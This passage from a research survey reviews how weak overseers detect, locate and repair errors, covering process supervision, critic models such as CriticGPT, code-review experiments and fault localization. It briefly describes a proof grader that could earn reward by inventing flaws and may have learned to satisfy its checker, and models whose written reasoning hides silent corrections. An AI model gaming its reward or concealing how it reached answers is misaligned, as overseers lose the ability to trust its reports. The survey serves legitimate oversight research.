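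4. It rewrites each of these steps, repeats the checks, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that using both checks never exposes a problem later than using the first check alone. This is true by definition, because a second check can only add flags, some of which may be false alarms. The experiments are more informative, and they show that PRO barely improved on GoV, a method that checks blocks of steps in order, on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of four models, PRO located 80.7 percent of the errors and GoV located 79.7 percent, a difference of two solutions.

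PRO helped more with medical reasoning, where the researchers had planted errors. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40 percent of the errors and GoV located 28 percent, but PRO accepted fewer of the sound solutions, 71 percent compared with 82 percent. On the two measures combined, PRO did better with all four models, though it never found more than 42 percent of the errors. In arithmetic puzzles of adjustable size, GoV was slightly better on the smallest and PRO was 10 points better on the largest. This fits the idea that tracing an error back is most useful when the error has had many steps to spread through.

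Without the final choice among candidates, PRO located only 45 percent of the errors on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 68 percent for the full method and 56 percent for a version with none of its three additions. Exposing more suspicious places made localization worse unless the model could also identify which one was the cause.

Another approach is to state what each step relies on, as in premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), a 2025 method. In the pens solution, step 3 relies on the 71 pens from step 2 and on the bag size in the problem, and step 4 relies on the 7 bags from step 3 and on the price. A checker can then test whether each step follows from its stated premises. The error started at step 2, which doesn't follow from its premises. Steps 3 and 4 do follow from theirs and are wrong only because they build on an earlier wrong result. The overseer also has less to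 read at each step, though a missing or wrongly stated premise could hide the error.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PARC mainly helped a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B. On the grade-school problems, PARC raised the share of errors the model located from 46 to 58 percent, but lowered the share of sound solutions the model accepted from 98 to 84 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 located 78 percent of errors with PARC, compared with 81 percent when it read the whole solution, but it wrongly rejected fewer sound solutions with PARC.

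### What the labellers could do at each step

The human labellers in these studies rarely had to detect an error without help. OpenAI's labellers knew the right answer, and about 87 percent of the solutions in the main phase of the project ended in a wrong one. Uesato and colleagues set a harder test by having pairs of raters look for wrong steps in solutions with right answers. For a model trained on human-written solutions, at least one rater found a wrong step in 18.0 percent of the solutions, but both did in only 4.8 percent. Without a wrong final answer to alert them, the raters mostly disagreed about which solutions were faulty, even in grade-school mathematics.

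Finding the first wrong step was difficult even for experts who had a reference solution. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, the first three experts disagreed about more than half of the faulty solutions the researchers kept. Weaker models did much worse than strong ones at this task, though a corrected version of the solution or a list of premises helped some of them considerably.

Whether a repair worked depended on who had to continue the solution. Early in the PRM800K project, when every next step a model proposed was wrong, labellers could write one themselves and let the model continue. Lightman and colleagues found that the model often then wrote reasonable steps that led nowhere, or more wrong steps that needed constant human correction. They dropped the procedure and had labellers judge complete solutions instead. Repair was much easier for models with a reference solution. In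 a sample that Srivatsa and colleagues checked by hand, more than 93 percent of the corrected versions were right for most models.

Process supervision therefore demands a lot from a weak overseer. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers can train a system to design chip layouts by measuring each layout's area and power consumption, but labelling the individual design decisions would take detailed expert knowledge.

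## Critique models: pointing the overseer at a flaw

An overseer who can't judge every step can have another model search for errors. This model, called a critic, reads the work and writes objections describing where something is wrong and why. In the pens example, it might write that step 2 is wrong because 71 + 15 is 86, not 96. The overseer can then confirm the objection by doing one addition, without having to find the error or solve the problem herself.

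A critic helps an overseer only if checking the critic's objection is easier than finding the flaw unaided. An objection to the 8 leftover pens in step 3 would be harder to check, because the overseer would have to notice that nothing in the problem rules out a remainder.

False objections, like other false alarms, do more damage when most of the work is right, even if the overseer dismisses most of them. Suppose a critic objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, and the overseer upholds every valid objection and a fifth of the invalid ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, she catches 40 errors and wrongly rejects 2 right answers. If only 5 are wrong, she checks 23 objections, catches 4 errors and wrongly rejects about 4 right answers.

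### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to work this idea out in full, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. One summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a king called Steve, and the critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game.

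In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. In the model's own summaries, labelers found a flaw 54 percent of the time without critiques and 78 percent with them.

Persuasive but false critiques could have had the same effect. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and record the flaw. The same people later judged whether the labelers' objections were valid.

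| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labelers with critiques found many more of the planted flaws than labelers without critiques, but still missed more than half. They wrote more objections, and about the same share were valid, so they also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23.

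These labelers lacked attention rather than ability. The task took them ten minutes at most, and they could have written the summaries themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about overseers who could not have done the work.

### Knowing that an answer is bad without being able to say why

Saunders and colleagues also investigated whether a model can explain the flaws it can detect. They measured three abilities by the quality of the answers that each one produces:

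- Generation (G): the model writes one answer.
- Discrimination (D): the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critique (C): the model writes two answers and criticizes each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

A gap is the difference between two of these scores. Suppose one answer is good 50 percent of the time, discrimination raises this to 62 percent, and critique raises it to 57 percent. The 12-point gap between generation and discrimination measures how well the model can tell which of its answers is worse. The 7-point gap between generation and critique measures how much its critiques help a person choose.

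That leaves a gap of 5 points between critique and discrimination. Discrimination only requires the model to detect that an answer is bad, while a critique must also locate the flaw and explain it convincingly to a person. The gap therefore estimates how much an overseer loses when a model detects errors that it can't point out.

For summaries, discrimination beat critique by about the same margin at every model size. Discrimination also did better on 3-SAT, a logic task where the model chooses true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions and a critique names a condition they violate. Critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models close the gap.

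A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has identified a specific flaw. The model might, for example, recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor. The comparison also slightly favours critique, because a person filters out the model's bad guesses.

The critiques were less useful for repair. Large models wrote better summaries after reading a critique, but these summaries were better than revisions written without one only when the critique was the best of several. Writing several revisions without a critique and choosing the best seemed to work at least as well.

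### CriticGPT and its false alarms

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that quotes passages of the code and explains what is wrong with each. One program was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. The critic quoted the check and objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a reader can confirm by trying "/safedir2".

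The researchers wanted bugs with known descriptions, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic sometimes missed each bug. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that a contractor had already noticed. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote reviews, taking about 50 minutes on each. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63 percent of cases with natural bugs and more than 80 percent with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors'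 shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. The researchers could adjust how many it reported by changing how much they rewarded the critic for each passage it quoted. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims, and they don't know which balance is best for training.

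Contractors working with CriticGPT produced reviews that were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false or trivial comments, though still more than the reviews of contractors working alone. The contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and mostly checked it, often deleting comments but seldom adding any.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. In 24 percent of the cases where it objected to such an answer, a reviewer who saw the objection found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

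The programs were short, and a person had been able to describe each bug. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, which may be harder to locate and explain.

### Overseers who could not have done the work

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself. In the first experiments, 32 graduates answered exam questions after reading two other people's solutions, and some also read two critiques of those solutions. In mathematics, accuracy was 83 percent without the critiques and 91 percent with them. However, part of this improvement came from the extra work behind each answer. With about the same total effort, a majority vote among people who had read only solutions came within about 4 points of the accuracy with critiques on all five tasks.

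The researchers then used questions on which AI outperformed the participants. On hard mathematics questions, participants got 44 percent right alone, 69 percent after reading two solutions by Qwen2.5-72B, and 70 percent after also reading the model's critiques, so almost all of the improvement came from the solutions. Critiques helped more with English questions and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, raising accuracy from 59 to 67 percent. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy slightly in both cases, though differences of a few points may be due to chance.

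Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found no overall advantage for simple forms of assistance when evaluators knew the model was usually right. In one of their two studies, seeing arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. A weak overseer of a more capable system will have less of this advantage.

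### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An overseer may reject faulty work because of a mistaken objection. A test that scores only verdicts counts this as a success, but anyone who acts on the objection will change something correct and leave the actual error in place.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, built five datasets that can expose such cases:

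| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted them and the researchers reviewed them |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts revised most of them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both right and wrong answers |
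| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted bugs and wrote arguments about the programs |

For most of the datasets, a model judges whether a solution is flawed and, if so, describes the error. Another model then compares this description with an expert's, and the critique gets credit only if both identify the same error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a strict version of this rule for proofs, in which an objection counts only if it names the same specific defect as the expert referees did, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition.

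On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Human experts had a similar gap. They were right 92 percent of the time about whether an argument described a program correctly, but their explanations matched the reference in only 60 percent of the flawed cases. GPT-4 wrote an argument for the correct verdict on each of the 648 programs, sometimes because the prompt had suggested that verdict. Annotators found faults in 323 of these arguments.

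Some mismatches may again come from disagreement about where an error begins. On GPQA Diamond Plus, even a model that saw the correct solution next to the flawed one picked the same first error as the expert only 74 percent of the time.

Newer models also reject work for the wrong reasons. In July 2026, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models check 888 proofs at university level and compared their objections with experts' analyses. The experts marked the first fatal error in each invalid proof, because the earliest slip in a proof is often trivial. The published scores imply the following:

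| | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected, reason wrong or incomplete | Invalid proofs rejected, reason right | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 27% | 18% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 15% | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 10% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 3% | 35% | 4% |
| Average of all 11 tested | 43% | 12% | 45% | 15% |

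GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. But in this test, detecting errors was a bigger problem than locating them. All four models in the table accepted more invalid proofs than they rejected for wrong reasons, on average more than three times as many.

Training on verdicts alone can encourage wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs. It could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on that check too. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before. Because the second model also measured this quality, the grader may partly have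 learned to satisfy that model.

Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check flaws. In the last two training rounds, they labeled new proofs using many automated analyses and checks of this kind, without human annotators.

### Critiques that carry a witness

An overseer can check an objection most easily when it comes with something she can test. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that every critique include a witness, which is evidence of an error that a checker can verify from a short excerpt of the work. A witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or two statements that contradict each other. In the pens example, the sum 71 + 15 = 86 is a witness against step 2, and an overseer can verify it without reading the other steps.

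The checker has a limited budget of time or computation and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. If it never upholds an invalid witness, every upheld critique proves that the work has the alleged fault. An answer that survives these critics may still be wrong. Critics can also object that nobody can verify an answer within the budget because it skips steps or leaves terms undefined. If the checker upholds this objection, the answer fails, so an author can't win by being obscure.

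Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and attempted one another's. When the panel of judge models disagreed about a critique, a person with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science decided. They then replaced the human adjudicators with each model in turn. Even with GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1. This is encouraging for weak overseers, though a ranking can stay the same despite many wrong individual decisions if they don't favour particular models.

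Four percent of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 percent for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and below half a percent for pairs of the strongest models. This count misses cases where both models made the same error.

Whether a critic catches a flaw also depends on what it has already seen. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that worked on open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed earlier drafts accepted intermediate versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. On another, a critic accepted a solution that relied on a technical claim its references didn't prove, and human referees later rejected the solution.

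Some flaws have no witness that a weaker checker can test. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments on philosophical and similar questions. One argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
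3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The objection in one critique is that premise 1 already contains a moral claim. Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, because premise 1 is only a statement of what somebody believes. They gave almost full marks to another critique, which places the moral claim in premise 2. Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. That critique included a precise location and a plausible reason. The model could not test it by calculation or with a counterexample, and accepted it.

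### Repair without a reported error

A model can also recover from an error that nobody has pointed out. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the long reasoning that models write before a separate final answer, then let the models continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a result of $20, but the final answer gave the correct $18.

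On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake silently in 55 to 78 percent of cases and openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43 percent of cases and silently in 20 percent. Silent recovery also occurred on unpublished problems, so memorized answers can't fully explain it. It persisted when the researchers hid the question while the models wrote their final answers, which suggests that the models weren't simply solving the problem again.

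A model can write a false line in its reasoning and still give the right final answer, without acknowledging a correction. A critic that objects to the false line is right about the reasoning, but the final answer needs no repair. The overseer can't tell from the reasoning how the model reached that answer.

The models may detect more errors than they report. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations when it silently recovered from an error and those in ordinary correct runs. They then added this difference to the model's activations while it looked for errors in other solutions. On BIG-Bench Mistake, the dataset from the 2023 experiment, this raised the share of errors that Qwen3-4B located from 52 to 56 percent.

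The models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. On the same grade-school problems without planted errors, only 5 to 11 percent of wrong lines of reasoning ended in a right answer. The models could probably have done the sums where errors were planted, whereas their own mistakes more often involved something they couldn't do. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how often models repair their own.

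## Code review: what human and AI reviewers find and fix

Code review is the best-studied case of people checking other people's work. A reviewer usually receives a pull request, a proposed change to a program with the added and deleted lines marked and a short description of its purpose. She comments on particular lines and either approves the change or asks for a new version. When she comments on a defect, she has both detected and located it, whereas an approval gives only a verdict on the whole change. The author normally makes the repair, so a reviewer can be useful without being able to fix what she finds.

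Reviewers also look for things other than errors. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. They found that people reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge, kept team members aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. A team may therefore be happy with its reviews even if they miss many errors.

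### Telling reviewers what to look for

In 1976, Fagan set out a formal procedure for inspecting code, in which reviewers met to go through it. Later experiments tested how inspectors should read. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) summarizes four that compared reading with a checklist to reading without one. In one of them, students with a checklist found more defects and raised fewer false alarms. The other three, two of which used written software requirements instead of code, found no significant difference. These results may not apply to modern reviewers, who work separately, in their own time and without a fixed procedure.

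Braz and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on modern review. They had 150 people, 106 of them with at least three years of professional experience, review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two planted security flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups:

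| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the share of flaws they found from 12 to 54 percent, or about four and a half times. The paper describes these reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists brought no clear further improvement, although both had items that applied to the planted flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

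The instruction only changed what the reviewers were looking for, without indicating that the code contained an error or where it was. This was enough for many of them to find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Others lacked the knowledge to recognize a flaw. One reviewer with a checklist had considered the use of MD5 and judged it a good choice, so pointing out the line would not have helped, just as it would not have helped the models that checked clinical notes.

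*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), an earlier experiment, comes closer to separating detection from localization. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change to a program for managing employees' vacations. The change had two versions, and in both the program failed to check what a user had entered. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types text that the database treats as part of a command. The other accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit.

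After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Anyone who thought they had missed it could look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The warning revealed that the code contained a flaw and what general type it was. Of the 80 people who had missed the flaw, 60 still didn't find it after the warning, so knowing that it existed was clearly not enough for them. Nobody took a second look without a warning, so it is unclear how many of the other 20 succeeded because of the warning and how many only needed to look again.

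Familiarity with the flaw mattered more than the warning. Without a warning, 65 percent of reviewers found the SQL injection, but only 32 percent of those who were warned found the unchecked number. Some reviewers who missed the number explained that they had mistaken another planted bug, unrelated to security, for the vulnerability. They were right that the code was faulty but would have repaired the other bug.

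Both experiments measured only recall, not how often the same instructions would lead reviewers to object to sound code. If people who look for security problems also raise many more false alarms, the benefit will be smaller than it appears in the tables.

### When programmers know where to look

The reviewers in these experiments did not have to fix anything. Debugging studies also cover repair, but they start from a known failure, so detection is already complete.

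For *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave graduate students a tool that lists a program's lines from most to least suspicious, based on which lines run in failing and in passing tests. In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two faults. One fault made a square block in a version of the game Tetris move upwards when the player rotated it. The other made NanoXML, a library for reading structured text files, wrongly report that an opening and a closing tag didn't match. Each student had the list for one fault and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

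The list saved little time. On Tetris, students took an average of 12:42 minutes with it and 14:14 without it. On NanoXML, they took 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both problems, those with the list fixed Tetris significantly faster, in 8:51 minutes compared with 14:28. But Parnin and Orso formed this group after seeing who had succeeded, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison of all the students.

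In Parnin and Orso's study, ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, and only one of them stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. The researchers conclude that seeing a faulty line is generally not enough to understand the fault, and they treat understanding as a separate activity between localization and repair.

This doesn't quite show that knowing an error's location is of little use to a programmer, because the tool never told the students which line was faulty. It showed them many possibly faulty lines, and they had to decide for themselves whether each one was, which is detection on a smaller scale. A confirmed location might have helped them much more.

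An approximate location was sometimes good enough. In a follow-up with ten other students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th to 35th place in the list for half of them. Four of these five students compensated by starting from a higher-ranked line in the same function. Moving the faulty NanoXML line up from 83rd to 16th place didn't make students faster, but groups of five are too small for the results to be conclusive.

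The list may also have led to better repairs. The Tetris program had the wrong number of possible orientations for the square. Several students without the list left this error in place and changed the rotation calculation instead, so that the block stopped rising. None of the students with the list did this.

In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) tested 12 professionals, eleven software engineers and one researcher, on 27 real bugs in find and grep, two widely used programs for searching files and text. Each program had more than 15,000 lines of code that the participants had never seen. For each bug, they received a short report and a test that failed because of it. They named the lines needed to explain the bug, described its cause and wrote a patch.

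For most bugs, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same main location, and on average 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. Their patches were less reliable. Of the 290 patches, 97 percent passed the test that had failed, but only 63 percent were correct when the researchers reviewed them. Among the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the bug, 19 removed a symptom but left the cause, and 7 worked around the bug by changing something that should have stayed as it was.

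One bug in how find searches by date made it return files exactly two days old when a user asked for files less than two days old. The program read the minus sign in "-2", moved past it, and then read the input again from the new position, where only "2" remained. Participants could correct this by moving the position back after the first reading. One incorrect patch addressed the right cause but moved the position back only for a minus sign, so a search for files more than two days old, which uses a plus sign, still failed.

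These results allow a rough estimate of which step was the bottleneck. If the majority diagnosis was always right, participants diagnosed five in six bugs correctly. If, in addition, nobody wrote a correct patch from a wrong diagnosis, they must have correctly patched about 76 percent of the bugs they diagnosed correctly, since 63 percent of all patches were correct. Perfect diagnosis would then raise the share of correct patches from 63 to 76 percent, and perfect repair would raise it to 83 percent. The advantage of perfect repair over perfect diagnosis would be even larger if some patches were correct despite a wrong diagnosis.

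Repair therefore probably caused more of these professionals' failures than diagnosis did, even though they found diagnosis harder and spent an average of 32 minutes on it and 16 minutes on the patch. The participants might have caught some of the wrong patches if they had spent longer testing them.

About a third of all the patches passed the original test but were wrong. An overseer who sends work back for repair and then repeats only the check that exposed the error would accept them. These patches would fix the failure she knew about, but most would also introduce a new one without her noticing.

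Less skilled programmers would probably have done much worse. In a pilot study, Böhme and colleagues gave the same kind of task to five students who considered themselves advanced or expert in the programming language. The students submitted five patches between them in seven hours, while the professionals in the main study took about 21.5 hours for all 27 bugs.

### AI reviewers and the cost of a false alarm

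CriticGPT's drawback was its false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues built OpenAI's code reviewer for everyday use, they chose to accept somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They argue that people stop using a tool that wastes their time, however many errors it could have caught. In their account, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

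Suppose a programmer needs 10 minutes to check a comment and loses another 5 if it is a false alarm. If catching a serious bug saves an hour, the reviewer should report a suspected one when the chance that it is real exceeds 23 percent. If catching a minor problem saves only 12 minutes, the threshold is 88 percent. A correct comment about something trivial, like a spelling mistake in somebody's private notes, can take more time than it saves.

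False alarms matter less when a model reviews code to train another model, because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let the training reviewer be oversensitive. It can also receive extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real changes often has to guess what the author intended. For these reasons, they treat the two reviewers as separate tools.

Knowing where a possible error is makes it easier to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, describes a programmer who sometimes goes to the line an AI comment is attached to and reaches their own conclusion, or asks the AI follow-up questions.

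An AI reviewer can also raise fewer false alarms without missing more errors if it has more information. Most earlier systems received only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. The changed lines alone can't show that a change is wrong if the error comes only from how it interacts with other code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

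At OpenAI, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Code changes followed 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer is not much worse at overseeing its own model's work. They acknowledge that the measure is indirect and that the two sets of pull requests may differ.

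These rates measure how authors responded to comments, which depends only partly on whether the comments were right. An author may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer, or respond to a valid comment with a bad repair. The rates also exclude errors that the reviewer did not mention. DoorDash, a delivery company with its own AI reviewer, warns that acceptance rates and approving reactions can make a reviewer look useful. The company built DashBench, a test that replays past pull requests and checks whether a reviewer reports real problems that people can act on.

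Other benchmarks compare an AI reviewer's comments with ones that experienced engineers have verified. AACR-Bench, for example, uses a language model to judge whether two comments mean the same thing. Like ProcessBench, these benchmarks combine detection and localization in one score. They may also penalize a valid comment about an error the engineers missed.

### Reviewing twice as much code

AI-written code also affects how much attention human reviewers can give each change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90 percent of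 its pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly responded by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
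| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. Almost all of the extra human work was approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all, and the company's records don't show which.

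However, the code did not become visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that has become harder to maintain.

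Several things could explain why less human review did no visible harm. Many of the comments people stopped writing may not have been about defects, as at Microsoft in 2013, and reviewers given no instructions about security missed most of the flaws that Braz and colleagues planted. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. Or the errors may still be in the code, unnoticed. The company's data don't show which explanation is right.

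The AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same authors, and received about 9 percent more human comments. But they didn't have more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to have come from reading and discussing the code rather than repairing it. The company chose which changes to label as AI-written, and these may have been more complicated in ways that He and colleagues could not measure.

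Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source projects for AI research, whether a person reviews a change may depend more on how many changes its contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. People reviewed a roughly constant 80 percent or so of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated this gap. For contributors who submitted exceptionally many changes, the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

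Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to remove the pressure on human reviewers. For many participants in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the volume and pace of review had made AI assistance a necessity, and the interviews suggest that this existing workload is why people turn to AI reviewers. But the survey didn't support the idea that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up.

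## Tracing a known failure to its source in programs and agent runs

When a test fails or an agent doesn't complete its task, the overseer already knows that something is wrong, but she still has to find the error and fix it. Failed programs and agent runs therefore let researchers study localization almost on its own.

### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

The best-known automatic method, spectrum-based fault localization, doesn't require any understanding of the program. It records which lines each test runs, then ranks a line higher the more failing tests and the fewer passing tests run it. A common formula is the Ochiai score

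*f*/√(*F*(*f*+*p*))

where *F* is the number of failing tests, and *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. Suppose two tests fail. If both of them run a line and one passing test does too, the line scores 2/√(2×3), or 0.82. If six passing tests run it, it scores 2/√(2×8), or 0.50. The score can't separate lines that always run together, and a faulty line scores low if many passing tests run it without triggering the fault.

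Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, applied the formula to Defects4J, which then held 395 real bugs in Java programs. With the software most repair tools used at the time, a faulty line appeared in the ranking for 263 bugs, in the top ten for 140 and in first place for 45. They also built kPAR, a repair tool that tries a few standard kinds of edit on one suspicious line after another until all the tests pass. They ran it with the ranking alone and with increasingly exact information about each bug's true location.

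| What kPAR had | Bugs with a patch that passed all tests | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 49 | 18 |
| Ranking and the faulty file | 48 | 22 |
| Ranking and the faulty method | 49 | 23 |
| The faulty lines | 55 | 36 |

Perfect localization doubled the number of bugs kPAR repaired correctly. Giving it only the correct file accounted for 4 of the 18 extra repairs, and giving it the exact lines accounted for the other 14. The exact lines also made its patches more trustworthy. Of the bugs kPAR appeared to fix, it really fixed 37 percent when it had only the ranking and 65 percent when it had the lines. One reason is that kPAR stops at the first patch that passes the tests, which may change the wrong line.

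Repairing bugs was a bigger problem for kPAR than locating them, despite the paper's title. It fixed only 9 percent of the bugs even when given their exact locations. A perfect repairer that tried only the top-ranked line could have fixed up to 45 bugs, more than kPAR's 36. One that worked through the whole ranking could have fixed up to 263. These are upper limits because some bugs require changes in several places, and the ranking may include only one of them.

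### Locating bugs without running tests

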